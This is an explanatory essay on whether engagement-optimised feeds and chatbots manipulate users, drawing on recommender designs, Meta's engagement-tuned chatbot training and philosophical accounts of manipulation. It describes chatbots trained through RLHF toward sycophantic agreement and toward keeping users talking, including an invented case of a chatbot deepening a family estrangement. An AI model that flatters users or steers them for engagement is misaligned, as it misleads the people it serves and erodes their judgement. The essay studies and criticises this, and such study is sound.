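# Defining manipulation to cover the cumulative influence of engagement-optimised design

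## How engagement-optimised systems influence people

Engagement is the measured use of an online service, such as clicks, likes, watch time, messages sent and return visits. Engagement-optimised design means adjusting a service's software to raise these measures, as the makers of most large social media feeds and some chatbots do. A feed may use a formula that puts the videos a person will probably watch at the top, and a chatbot may be trained on the kind of reply that keeps people talking. Companies do this for commercial reasons. *Better Feeds*, an expert report for the Knight-Georgetown Institute (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), points out that platforms funded by advertising earn more when people stay longer, and that companies reward product teams for short-term gains in usage.

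Over months, an engagement-optimised service can change what a person believes and does, even if no single recommendation or reply has much effect. Whether that influence counts as manipulation is disputed. In familiar examples of manipulation, one person influences another, as when a parent uses guilt to get a grown-up child to visit, and a ranking formula does not fit these examples well.

### How a feed ranks posts

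In *How Platform Recommenders Work*, Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022) pieced together the common design of these systems from company blogs, papers by platform staff, journalism and leaked documents. Moderation filters first remove items that break the platform's rules. A quick, rough model then cuts the remainder, potentially millions of items, to about 500 candidates. A ranking stage scores and sorts the candidates. Finally, a re-ranking stage adjusts the order, for example so that a single news story does not fill the screen.

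Ranking is the stage that matters here. For each candidate, machine-learning models predict how likely this user is to like it, comment on it or share it, and how long they will look at it (the "dwell time"). A formula called the value model multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results. Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, a philosophical paper on recommendation and authenticity, gives a simplified version, in which Pr stands for probability:

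Value = 1 × Pr(like) + 3 × Pr(comment) + 10 × Pr(share) + 4 × (expected dwell time) − 6 × Pr(fake account) − 7 × Pr(low-quality news) − 10 × Pr(clickbait)

In an example with invented numbers, a system ranks two videos about sleep. A calm one has a 10% chance of a like, 1% of a comment and 1% of a share, and an expected viewing time of 0.5 minutes. It scores 0.10 + 0.03 + 0.10 + 2.00 = 2.23. A slightly more alarming one has an 8% chance of a like, 3% of a comment and 2% of a share, and an expected viewing time of 0.6 minutes. It scores 0.08 + 0.09 + 0.20 + 2.40 = 2.77, so the system ranks it first, although the user is less likely to like it.

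*Baseline and Incremental* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta scores a few hundred candidates per request for Instagram's main feed, using a weighted sum of engagement predictions. An automated search runs live tests on users and keeps the weights that do best on a few top-level metrics, so nobody has to decide that a share should count for ten likes. X published its ranking code in January 2026, and PPC Land reported that this code also orders everything by predicted engagement.

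A group that includes members of Instagram's policy staff argues in Lawfare that "engagement" is a poor summary of these systems. They say that ranking also draws on user surveys, the freshness of posts and other signals, and that a company that wants its platform to last has to care about more than clicks. This is partly fair, since the formula above has three penalty terms. But those penalties apply only to certain kinds of item, so the ranking of an honest, well-made video without clickbait still depends on its engagement score.

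The predictions come from records of what users did with earlier recommendations. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes LinkedIn's new ranking model, which takes in up to 1,000 of a member's recent post views and what the member did about each. In live tests, the model raised time spent by 2.10% and likes, comments and reshares by 3.52%. LinkedIn updates its feed-ranking models every day on the newest reactions, so how people react to what the system shows them alters what it shows next.

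The loop becomes harder to interpret if watching also changes the person. *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (2025) models this mathematically. At each step, the recommender shows a user an item with some stance, the user's opinion determines how long they watch, watching shifts the opinion, and the recommender receives the watch time. The model describes how such a loop would run and is not evidence that any particular app has changed anyone's opinions. It does show that it is hard to tell from behavioural data whether a system is learning a user's preferences or changing them, a difficulty also raised in *The EU's AI Act needs to address critical manipulation methods*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site.

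### How a chatbot goes through a similar loop

The most detailed public account of a chatbot tuned for engagement comes from Meta. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, explain how the company improved the AI characters that people talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. One turn of the cycle goes roughly like this:

1. Meta releases a version of the chatbot, logs conversations, and filters them for privacy and safety.
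2. Trained annotators compare alternative replies and mark the more engaging one.
3. Engineers use these choices to train a reward model, a program that gives any reply a score. Other models predict how users will react, for instance whether they will write again within ten minutes or give a thumbs up.
4. Existing models write several replies to each sampled conversation, and the best-scoring reply joins the training data if it clears a threshold. Further training then makes high-scoring replies more likely.
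5. A random group of users, typically 10% of traffic, gets the new version for a week. Meta compares their engagement with that of a control group, and the cycle starts again.

Seven of the eight versions that Meta tested after the public launch in July 2024 raised engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth (roughly, how regularly people used the chatbot) and 19.4% in depth (how much they used it, among those who used it at all). One version failed, with depth down 2.9%, because training had optimised too heavily for an unreliable part of the reward model.

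Meta relies mainly on annotators' judgements, with user approval as only one input, because it found raw user signals noisy. The reinforcement learning improves one reply at a time, with the conversation so far held fixed, and the live test lasts seven days, so neither would measure how a year of conversations affects someone.

General-purpose assistants go through a related process, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare replies and training favours the kind they prefer. It can produce sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the mechanism. If raters lean towards replies that agree with the user, the reward model can come to give agreement a higher score. In the idealised case, training then reweights every possible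 reply:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

Here β measures how strongly training favours higher-scoring replies. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model agrees with users half the time before training, that agreeing replies score 0.2 higher than the rest, and that β is 5. The odds of agreement rise by a factor of e, about 2.7, so the model agrees 73% of the time after training. At a β of 10 it agrees 88% of the time. A slight preference among raters can therefore produce a strong tendency in the model. Shapira and colleagues also show that the effect nearly vanishes where the model was already almost certain how to answer, which is not the case for questions such as who was in the wrong in a family quarrel.

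A feed mostly selects from things other people have made, whereas a chatbot writes something new to fit what the user has just said and, with memory switched on, can carry details from one conversation to the next. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) hypothesise that this strengthens the feedback loop between user and system, but they have not measured the effect.

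### A video feed and an agreeable chatbot

Two invented cases make the problem concrete.

In the feed case, a woman who sleeps badly watches some videos about bedtime routines. She lingers on the ones that mention supplements, and by spring her feed includes many of those and some about fasting. By autumn it is mostly people describing how their doctors failed them and what they did instead. After a year she distrusts her own doctor and has stopped taking a drug he prescribed. Every video was truthful and calm, and each was only slightly more extreme than what she had watched the week before.

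In the chatbot case, a man has fallen out with his brother and talks it over every night with a chatbot that tends to agree with him. Each reply is kind and offers a reasonable reading of what he has said. The chatbot never makes up facts or tells him what to do. After some months he is certain that his brother acted out of malice, and the two no longer speak.

Li and colleagues describe someone much like the brother, a person who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that others cannot be trusted. They present this as an illustration, not evidence that it happens with every system. For the feed, there is at least a known reason to expect drift. Moehring and colleagues quote a 2018 note in which Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, reported that people engage more with content the closer it comes to breaking the rules, even when they say afterwards that they dislike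 it. Zuckerberg called this pattern natural, but Moehring and colleagues reply that recommender systems help to create it by rewarding creators who make such content. Either way, ranking by engagement would favour the slightly more extreme video.

Still, Li and colleagues note that such spirals do not always escalate, because other people and events pull in other directions. The woman's viewing history would also look the same if she had become interested in alternative medicine on her own and the feed had adapted to that interest.

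### Output, design and path

One can judge influence like this at three levels, and the answers may differ.

| Level | What to examine | Feed case | Chatbot case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | One video or one reply | Truthful, within the rules | Kind, plausible |
| Design | The ranking or training behind the outputs, set against an alternative | Ranking by predicted engagement | Training that favours agreement |
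| Path | The sequence over time, and what became of the person | From sleep tips to refusing a medicine | From a quarrel to estrangement |

Platforms mostly check outputs by defining forbidden content and counting how often people see it. *Social Media Harm Abatement* (Lubin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows how much this can miss. Facebook reported that only 0.08% of content views broke its bullying and harassment policy, while 11% of 13-to-15-year-olds in surveys said they had been bullied in the past seven days. Part of the gap arises because the first figure is a share of views and the second is a share of people. At Facebook's reported rate, a teenager who scrolls past 1,250 posts in a week would on average meet one violating post. Lubin, Liu and colleagues attribute the rest of the gap to policies that do not capture what users experience as harmful.

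In the two cases, the output check finds nothing, however many outputs one samples. Moehring and colleagues classify this as harm from using a product "even if no particular item is objectionable", and their examples include compulsive use and lost sleep. *Boosting metacognition in entangled human-AI interaction to navigate cognitive-behavioral drift* (2026) calls the change in the person "cognitive drift", meaning a gradual, systematic shift in beliefs, confidence and how someone interprets events.

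A system's design and a user's path through it can also call for different judgements. A ranking formula might leave nearly everyone unharmed but seriously harm one user in a thousand. A lonely person might talk himself into an estrangement in conversations with a chatbot whose training nobody could fault.

### What "cumulative" and "non-identifiable" mean

Cumulative influence is a change in belief, desire or behaviour that many outputs produce together, each with a small effect. These effects need not simply add up. Li and colleagues observe that repeating an answer can make it seem more credible, and that the same request persuades better once trust has grown, so the order of outputs matters as well as their number. Cumulative influence is not wrong in itself, since learning a language also works this way.

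Influence is non-identifiable when it appears in a comparison of two designs but nobody can trace it to a particular output. Suppose that 60 of every 1,000 people stop taking a medicine under one ranking formula, and 40 of every 1,000 under another. The choice of formula affected about 20 people in every 1,000, but no single video accounts for the difference. Two other facts about such cases are easily confused with this one. First, nobody intended the result, because the engineers were trying to increase watch time, not to affect whether people took their medicine. Second, no particular user can prove that the system changed them, because 40 of the 60 would have stopped anyway and nothing distinguishes them from the other 20.

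"Non-identifiable" may mean that there is no output to blame, no one who intended the outcome, or no provable victim. These problems do not always occur together. In *Manipulation*, Sunstein describes a 2012 experiment in which Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 users for a week. People who saw fewer negative posts then wrote fewer negative posts themselves. Nobody could identify the post responsible, or a user who would certainly have written differently with an unaltered feed. But the researchers did intend to influence users, since they had set out to test whether they could affect people's emotions.

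### Manipulation and its neighbours

Rational persuasion gives a person honest reasons, so that they hold the new belief as their own. Coercion uses force or the threat of it, usually openly. Deception intentionally causes someone to believe something false, with or without an outright lie. Nudging changes how options are laid out without removing or forcing any of them. Manipulation, on a common working definition, is influencing someone in order to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding, though philosophers have proposed several stricter accounts.

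Neither running case involves force or a false statement. Persuasion fits some of the individual videos, but nobody gave the woman a reason to watch them in that order. The feed's ordering looks most like a nudge, but people usually think of a nudge as affecting a single choice, and this went on for a year. Sunstein asks which of eight puzzle cases are manipulative. The first is an engagement-maximising video feed, and the others include hidden hotel fees and frightening cigarette labels.

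The working definition above comes from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote with guidance from more than 100 experts. They acknowledge that researchers disagree about where legitimate influence ends. Their section on manipulation is in a chapter on malicious use, but it also lists "unintended manipulative effects". They report that multiple studies have found that AI products optimised for engagement, such as some companion chatbots, can foster psychological dependence, reinforce harmful beliefs or encourage dangerous actions. They also say that training on human feedback may reward models for manipulating users.

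This supports the chatbot case better than the feed case, because Bengio and colleagues say the role of systems that distribute content, such as social media platforms, needs more research. They also found little systematic evidence that AI manipulation is widespread outside the laboratory. Their phrase is hard to reconcile with their definition. If manipulating someone means influencing them to achieve a goal, anyone who calls an unintended effect manipulative must explain whose goal it served. The company's goal was engagement, and nobody aimed to end the man's relationship with his brother.

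## What manipulation is, on the main philosophical accounts

Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is, although people readily apply the word to guilt trips, nagging, peer pressure and gaslighting (making someone doubt their own judgement). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), which Robert Noggle revised in March 2026, sorts most accounts into three rough groups, which treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as a kind of trickery or as a kind of pressure. Noggle, who has a leading account of his own, treats the view that manipulation is hidden influence as a version of the bypassing view, but in debates about online services it has become a separate position.

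Philosophers test a definition by trying it on examples. It is too narrow if it leaves out something most people would call manipulation, and too broad if it takes in something innocent. To see why the feed and the chatbot are hard cases, it helps to look for four elements:

- **Act:** something influences the person in the way the account describes.
- **Faulty state:** the person ends up with a belief, desire or emotion that is mistaken or out of proportion.
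- **Concealment:** the person cannot see the influence at work.
- **Manipulator:** someone brings this about, with the state of mind the account requires.

Few accounts ask for all four.

### Bypassing or subverting reason

In *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, Gorin (2014) describes the view that manipulators intentionally bypass or subvert another person's rational capacities. These are the abilities to check one's beliefs for logic, weigh options against one's values, adjust both when new information arrives, and act on the result. Gorin considers this view dominant, if any view is, but argues against it.

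An influence bypasses these capacities if it doesn't engage them at all. The usual example is subliminal advertising. If a message to drink Coke, shown too briefly for anyone to notice, made people buy one, it would do so without any reasoning by them. (Noggle thinks popular accounts wildly exaggerate how well this works.) But most manipulation does engage these capacities. In one of Gorin's counterexamples, a presidential candidate who doubts that God exists quotes Scripture to attract religious conservatives. His plan works only if his listeners reason from what they hear and conclude that he is like them and deserves their vote.

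Subverting, a weaker notion, covers influence that makes someone's reasoning go wrong. Gorin describes a doctor who does not want to spend scarce resources on a 90-year-old patient with at most six months to live. Instead of telling her that 90% of patients survive the treatment, he tells her that 10% do not, which is equally true, and she declines the treatment.

Gorin argues that even this version is too narrow. Suppose someone plans to tell you an enormous lie in two months' time, and until then tries to win your trust with sensible advice, sound arguments and true claims you can easily check. Then they have to leave the country and never tell the lie. Gorin holds that they were manipulating you all along, although everything they said helped you to think well. A sceptic could reply that they were only preparing to manipulate you. The example is unusual in this literature because it involves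 a long series of acts, each harmless on its own. A plan connects these acts, but nobody had a plan for the woman with the video feed or the man with the chatbot.

The bypassing account therefore doesn't fit either case at the level of the individual act. The woman followed the videos and drew conclusions from them, and the man argued his case every night. The subversion account is more plausible. A feed that shows someone many stories of doctors who failed and few of doctors who succeeded leaves them to reason from a lopsided sample. A chatbot that tends to agree gives the man what looks like a second opinion but is largely his own. But there is no manipulator, since nobody set out to make either of them reason badly.

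Gorin himself proposes that manipulation is influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons", a phrase the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes from a later paper. The person planning the lie would have said whatever built trust, and what they said only happened to be true. Apart from the word "deliberately", the definition describes both systems well. The feed's formula penalises clickbait and low-quality news, but it has no term for whether a video gives the woman good reason to change her mind. A chatbot trained towards agreement will often agree with people who are wrong.

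### Trickery

In 1996 Noggle proposed that a manipulative action is an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that govern them. He compared it to adjusting a person's "psychological levers". Ideally, people attend to beliefs that are true and relevant, want what they think they have most reason to want, and feel emotions that draw their attention to what matters. Noggle applies the manipulator's own version of these ideals, so someone who frightens you about a danger he believes is real is not manipulating you, even if he is wrong.

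The best example is Iago in Shakespeare's *Othello*. He knows that Desdemona is faithful, but he works to make her husband believe otherwise and feel unjustified jealousy. The account also explains why emotional appeals can be innocent. If a speaker describes starving children vividly so that you give their suffering the weight he thinks it deserves, he is moving you towards the ideal. *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes trickery as the most influential account, but goes on to reject it.

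Nagging is the standard counterexample to Noggle's account. A teenager who asks for a new phone every day until her parents give in need not have caused any false belief or misplaced emotion. Gorin adds that people sometimes manipulate others into doing what the manipulator considers right, which is hard to describe as an attempt to make someone fall short. Noggle could answer that the process leading someone to the right action may still be faulty.

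Barnhill, in *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, argues that Noggle's account is nearly right but too broad, and she narrows it in several steps. She counts an attempt as manipulation only if it succeeds and works directly on beliefs, desires or emotions. By this test, a father who secretly gives his daughter ecstasy so that she will agree to cancel a trip has not manipulated her. In an invented scene, Karl Rove tells George W. Bush that decisions that look tough will get him re-elected, and Bush acts on this. Barnhill counts this as advice rather than manipulation, even though Bush is more self-interested than he ought to be. She therefore requires that the person falls short in a way that is typically against their self-interest, or likely to be so in the circumstances. She also wanted to exclude lying and intimidation, but found no principled way to do it.

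In his opening chapter, *Defining Manipulation*, Sunstein (2025) objects that manipulation can leave people better off, for example by getting them to give up smoking. The word "typically" in Barnhill's definition partly answers this objection. She counts it as manipulation when a nurse flirts with a stubborn patient to get him to take his heart medicine, although the medicine is good for him.

In her view, baking cookies before buyers come to view a house is manipulation, but putting fresh cookies in a bakery's open window is not, because the smell is a poor reason to buy a house and an acceptable one to buy a cookie. By the same reasoning, predicted watch time may be a fair basis for choosing the comedy clips in someone's feed but a poor one for choosing what they hear about their medicine.

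Both running cases plausibly include a faulty state. The woman's distrust of her doctor and the man's certainty about his brother's malice both seem stronger than their evidence supports, though this depends on facts that the stories leave open, since the doctor may be bad and the brother may be malicious. On Noggle's 1996 account, neither case has a manipulator, because nobody tried to produce a state that they themselves considered faulty. Werner (2024) calls accounts like this one "influencer-centered" in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*.

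Barnhill's account differs in that an influence could satisfy her published 2014 definition without anyone having intended it, although she was probably not thinking of ranking formulas. Her workshop draft says "intentionally" and refers to the manipulator's ideals, but the published definition does neither. The chatbot fits it fairly well, since it speaks directly to the man's beliefs and feelings. It is doubtful whether the feed "directly" influences someone by choosing the next video, and Barnhill admits that this notion is imprecise.

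### Pressure short of coercion

Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, in a 1986 book on informed consent, describe a doctor who makes clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient is not convinced that he needs it, but takes it to stay on good terms. Refusing would have been awkward and difficult, but not overwhelmingly so, which means the doctor has neither coerced him nor persuaded him with reasons. On this account, manipulation lies on a scale between rational persuasion, which exerts no pressure, and coercion, which exerts more than anyone could reasonably be expected to resist.

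The pressure account covers the teenager who nags, peer pressure and emotional blackmail. It does not cover Iago, who tricks Othello without pressuring him, so most philosophers who write about pressure claim only that it is one form of manipulation. Joel Rudinow suggested in 1978 that manipulation works either by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness.

A definition with "or" in it covers more cases, but leaves open what they have in common. Cardiff University's *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories* (2024), a blog post on digital influence, adds that definitions listing many features can give designers conflicting requirements, such as being transparent and preventing harm. Noggle's newest proposal, the Mistake Account (2025), is meant to unite trickery and pressure by treating both as ways of getting someone to make a mistake. Trickery makes them adopt a faulty mental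 state, and pressure makes them act against their own better judgement. Noggle concedes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that it remains to be seen whether people will accept this view of pressure.

Neither running case involves much pressure. The woman would lose nothing by closing the app, and the chatbot's replies do not turn cold if the man defends his brother, so the act is missing, whatever one thinks about the other elements. But if the woman had decided to sleep at eleven and was still watching at one, her late viewing could be, on the Mistake Account, a mistake of the kind that pressure produces. Her new opinion of her doctor would have to qualify separately, as a faulty belief. Even within one app, we may therefore need different arguments for a feature that keeps people watching and a ranking that changes their minds.

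### Hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if the person is not aware of it and could not easily become so. Strictly, only covertness is essential on this account; exploiting a weakness is the means, and close targeting makes it more effective. The paper's clearest example is a Facebook strategy memo about identifying moments when teenagers felt vulnerable and showing them advertisements then, a practice the company denies. Few teenagers would know why a particular advertisement had appeared at that moment.

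They use two invented cases to explain why they put so much weight on hiding. In both, you love martinis but ought not to drink. In the first, your friends parade martinis in front of you until you have one. In the second, friends who want you to stay sober post articles about the calories in alcohol where they know you will see them, and you decide not to drink. They argue that only the second group has manipulated you, even though it led you to the better decision, because you thought that decision was entirely your own. You knew what the first group was doing and could take it into account.

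The main objection is that manipulation is sometimes open. In Barnhill's example, Janice has booked a holiday in Brazil, and her father, who thinks she should save her money, tells her all weekend that her parents will be sick with fear. She feels guilty and cancels, though she may know exactly what he is doing and how. Sunstein gives an example from his own family. His grandmother, wanting a visit, told his mother, "We'll probably die soon." His mother felt manipulated, but nobody had deceived her. Something similar happens online. Cardiff University's post cites a 2021 study of dark patterns (interfaces that steer users into choices they would not otherwise make) whose title quotes a participant: "I am definitely manipulated, even when I am aware of it."

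Defenders of the hidden-influence view reply that if Janice cannot resist the guilt, her father has coerced her, and if she can resist but does not, she has simply acted on a bad reason. In both cases, they argue, she knows what is influencing her, so the decision is still hers and he has not manipulated her.

This is consistent, but it means giving up much of what people ordinarily call manipulation. It also stretches coercion to cover a father's complaints, which involve no force or threat. Other philosophers say the manipulator's intention must be hidden, not the influence. That fits Janice's father, who talks about danger when his real concern is money, but not the teenager who makes no secret of wanting a phone.

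A more modest version of the view is easier to defend. Alan Strudler, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, argued in 2005 that covert influence of a certain kind is sufficient for manipulation but not necessary for it. Open guilt trips are then no objection, because they can be another kind of manipulation. This version would be enough for judging a feed, since one can ask whether the feed's influence is hidden without settling Janice's case.

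Sunstein also finds it unclear what people have to be able to see. Someone looking at a frightening picture on a cigarette packet does not know the psychology that makes it effective. Defenders of the hidden-influence account reply that people rely on reasonable assumptions, and anyone can guess that a health authority put the picture there to discourage smoking. But the influence would be hidden in the relevant sense if the alcohol industry had paid for the warnings in order to turn smokers into drinkers.

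By this test, concealment is easier to find in a year of videos than in any one of them. The woman knows that an app picks her videos and probably assumes that it shows her things she likes, which is roughly true on a given evening. But she may well not guess that the videos are moving her gradually in one direction, and she has no easy way to find out what another formula would have shown her. The man can see that the chatbot is agreeable, but he is less likely to realise that it might have agreed just as warmly with his brother.

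More visible features are harder to call manipulative on the hidden-influence view. Uber, for example, used to queue a driver's next trip automatically before the current one had ended, but drivers understood what was happening, even if they felt pressed to continue. The same is presumably true for viewers of a video app that starts the next clip by itself.

The gradual changes, too, lack a manipulator. Susser and colleagues hold that manipulation requires someone to intend the influence to be hidden. Everyone knows that some causes of their behaviour lie outside their awareness, and finding one that is hidden by accident is not like discovering that another person has been interfering.

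### Sunstein's definition

Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar at Harvard, doubts that any single definition covers all manipulation. He works through eight versions, looking for one that is good enough for policy and law. In the simplest broad version, manipulation is influence that "does not respect its victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice". The version he prefers for legal purposes adds that the influence must be intended to affect thought or action and must not involve lies or deception, which have their own names. He also thinks manipulation is a matter of degree.

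One of Sunstein's examples is making an offer so complicated that people cannot understand it properly and end up making the choice the seller wants. This may not be trickery, but it leaves people less able to decide for themselves. Sunstein accepts that the definition is a little too broad, because talking down to someone also fails to respect their capacity to deliberate but does not necessarily manipulate them.

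He also points out cases that it misses, in which a good decision does not depend on deliberation. People fall in love without weighing reasons, and a seducer can still manipulate them. Another example is a girl who cries because her mother is not coming to her school play. Real tears are information that the mother ought to consider, but if the girl is faking them, she is manipulating her mother. The chatbot's agreement raises a similar problem, though nobody is faking anything. Because the chatbot mostly agrees with people, the man learns much less about his quarrel from its agreement than he would from that of a friend who sometimes disagrees.

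Sunstein's preferred definition requires fairly little of a manipulator. The influence must be intended to affect thought or action, but the wording does not say that anyone must intend the particular change that results. A company that ranks videos by predicted watch time intends people to watch for longer, which is arguably enough. On a stricter reading, the definition covers the extra hour of viewing but not the woman's decision to stop taking her medicine, which nobody intended. It is also disputable whether the feed does what the definition describes, because giving someone more of what she lingers on does not obviously show disrespect for her capacity to choose, and might even look like deference to her choices.

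### From one person's act to a design

These accounts mostly describe one person influencing another. In *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, Jongepier and Klenk take Iago as their paradigm. They observe that with YouTube videos or personalised search results, it is hard to say who did the manipulating, if that question makes sense at all. Most of the examples in these accounts are short. Nagging, gaslighting and Gorin's two-month plan take longer, but each involves one person who wants something throughout.

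One can apply an account of manipulation to a design by replacing the manipulator's act with a comparison between designs. One then asks whether users reason worse with one ranking formula than with a feasible alternative, rather than whether a remark made someone reason badly. The subversion account and Gorin's idea about tracking reasons both still work well when restated this way. Gorin has applied his idea to a design himself. In Jongepier and Klenk's summary, he argues that likes and retweets on Twitter turned conversation partly into a game and gave people new "game reasons" for saying things.

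Noggle's 1996 account cannot be adapted to cover cumulative influence, because little of it remains without an attempt and a manipulator's ideals. Barnhill's published wording needs hardly any change. The pressure account can be restated to cover features that make it hard to leave, but not the gradual changes in the two cases. The hidden-influence view can be restated in part. It also includes the idea of manipulative practices, meaning strategies that a reasonable person should expect to lead to manipulation, and a company's choice of ranking formula could be one. But its definition of manipulation still requires intentional hiding, so this helps only if one drops that condition.

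| Account | Act | Faulty state | Concealment | Manipulator | Can it be restated for a design? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason | Fails in both cases | Not required | Not required | Fails | Yes, but it does not fit these cases |
| Subverting reason, as Gorin sets it out | Plausible in both | Not a separate requirement | Not required | Fails | Yes |
| Trickery (Noggle, 1996) | Plausible in both | Plausible in both | Not required | Fails | No |
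| Falling short of ideals (Barnhill, published wording) | Plausible for the chatbot, doubtful for the feed | Plausible in both | Not required | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Pressure | Fails in both cases | Not required | Not required | Fails | Yes, but it does not fit these cases |
| Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Plausible in both | Not required | Plausible over months, weak for one output | Fails | In part |
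| Disrespect for deliberation (Sunstein, preferred version) | Open to dispute | Not required | Not required | Met on a loose reading | Yes, on that reading |

If Barnhill's definition did not require a manipulator who intends to lead people astray, it would cover a teacher who honestly passes on a mistaken idea that harms her pupils, and hardly anyone would call that manipulation. A definition that fits designs therefore needs something to replace that intention, and Michael Klenk suggests carelessness about whether one's influence gives people good reasons.

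## Whether manipulation requires intention

Most of the accounts above fail to cover the feed and the chatbot for the same reason, which is that they require a manipulator with certain intentions. A company could use this as a defence:

1. Nothing is manipulation unless someone intends to manipulate.
2. A ranking formula or a chatbot has no intentions.
3. The people who built it intended only to raise engagement.

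It would follow that engagement-optimised systems never manipulate anyone, whatever effects they have.

However, "intends to manipulate" can mean several things. *Interpersonal Manipulation* asks whether a manipulator must aim to put someone in a faulty state of mind or only in a particular one. An even weaker requirement, like the one in Sunstein's preferred definition, is that someone intends to influence behaviour at all. The defence fails on that reading because the company wants people to watch for longer. It works only if manipulation requires a more specific intention, such as to mislead people or to hide the influence from them.

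### Influence that is indifferent to reasons

Werner invents a character, Egon, who casts doubt on the view that manipulators must intend to mislead. Egon sincerely believes that other people are in their ideal state when their beliefs, desires and emotions serve him. He deceives people and plays on their feelings to get his way. On Noggle's 1996 account he never manipulates anyone, because he never moves people away from what he considers ideal for them. Werner finds this result puzzling. Noggle's account would also excuse a company whose staff sincerely believed that more time on their app was good for everyone.

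Michael Klenk, a philosopher of technology at Delft, looks instead at what manipulators fail to care about. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, gives a definition with two conditions. Someone acts manipulatively if and only if:

- they aim to get another person to do, think or feel something by some method, and
- they disregard whether that method reveals to the person any reasons there may be for doing, thinking or feeling it.

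Suppose a car salesman flatters you because flattery sells cars. He may believe that you have good reasons to buy the car, and he may be right. He still acts manipulatively on this definition, because he would have flattered you whether or not the flattery helped you see those reasons. A politician can act manipulatively even with sound arguments, if he uses them only because they win votes.

The 2021 definition still requires an aim, and Klenk treats manipulation as something people do intentionally. In *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2024), Klenk suggests that "aim" can also be read as the function of a design. The function of a hard-to-cancel subscription is to keep subscribers, even if no particular employee had that in mind. The function of YouTube's "watch next" recommendations is to keep people watching. In the blog post *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024), Klenk points out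 that nothing in such a system checks whether an extremist video gives the viewer any reason to watch it. On the functional reading, the system is therefore manipulative whatever its designers intended.

Another of his examples is automated A/B testing, in which software shows different versions of a page to different visitors and adopts the one that performs best. That version may contain a dark pattern that the company never intended to use. Instagram's automated search for ranking weights follows the same procedure on a larger scale.

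Klenk proposes testing whether an influence is indifferent in this sense by comparing what a system shows people with what it would have shown them if its purpose had been to reveal reasons. A large difference would be a sign of manipulation. A feed built to help the woman judge her medicine would presumably have included some patients whose doctors were right.

The obvious objection to Klenk's definition is that it makes a lot of careless talk manipulative. A man who wants company at a party tells his friend "Come on, you'll love it" without thinking about whether she will. He is trying to influence her and doesn't care whether his words give her a reason to go. Klenk accepts that his definition covers a lot, including much ordinary buying and selling, but replies that an influence can be manipulative without being wrong, all things considered. Parents often get small children to do things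 by whatever method works, and he suspects that this is often permissible.

If manipulation is as common and as often harmless as this reply implies, calling a feed manipulative doesn't tell us whether anyone should object to it. In later work, however, Klenk describes manipulation as morally dubious and concedes that a definition on which all generative AI is manipulative would be unhelpful. A reasonable compromise, which he also mentions, is that manipulation always counts against an action but other considerations can outweigh it. It would count for very little in the case of the party and for much more in a year of videos about medicine.

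Some areas of law already regulate manipulation without requiring intention. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) notes that market manipulation in finance must be intentional in the United States but not in the United Kingdom. The EU's AI Act likewise refers to "the objective, or the effect" of distorting behaviour.

Klenk's and Sunstein's definitions share a more serious gap when applied to the feed. The feed's function is to keep the woman watching, so the definitions cover her extra viewing but not obviously her new distrust of her doctor. They would cover the distrust too if changing her opinions were a way of keeping her watching, which depends on how the system works.

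### What it would mean for a machine to intend something

A ranking formula has no wishes or plans in the ordinary sense, so it seems safe to say it has no intentions. Carroll and colleagues do not dispute this as a claim about minds, but they propose a more limited notion, in which a system has intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They stress that meeting this definition does not show whether the system has a mind or moral status, and that its designers remain responsible for it. Intent is one of four dimensions they use to describe manipulation by AI systems, along with incentive, covertness and harm.

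A system has an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour raises its score in training. Researchers can look for incentives by drawing a causal influence diagram, which shows what the system chooses, what its choices affect, and what it is scored on. If a path runs from the system's choices through the user's preferences to its score, the system has an incentive to influence those preferences. Deciding what belongs in the diagram can be hard. Even when a system has an incentive for a behaviour, it may never discover that behaviour, perhaps because it has too little data.

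Testing for intent means checking whether the system chooses an output because of its effect on the user. One set of criteria, which Hal Ashton drew up with criminal law in mind, requires that the system had alternatives, could observe the result, foresaw it and benefited from it. Another test is to change how users respond. If flattery stops working and the system switches to guilt, it appears to have been planning for the effect. Foresight is especially difficult to establish in language models, because whatever they represent about the world is not stored in an easily readable form.

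Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Researchers can ask users about this directly, but users may be mistaken about how the system works, and the question may prompt them to say that the system influenced them. A less direct method is to measure how well users understand the system, for instance by asking them to predict what it will do.

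Showing harm requires estimating how a person would have fared otherwise. Their earlier self is a poor comparison, because people change anyway, often for the better. Some researchers try to estimate how preferences would have shifted without the recommender, but "without" could mean a random feed, a chronological one, a competitor's app or no app at all. Carroll and colleagues also suggest asking people how much time they want to spend on Facebook next month, or whether they approve of a change after it has happened.

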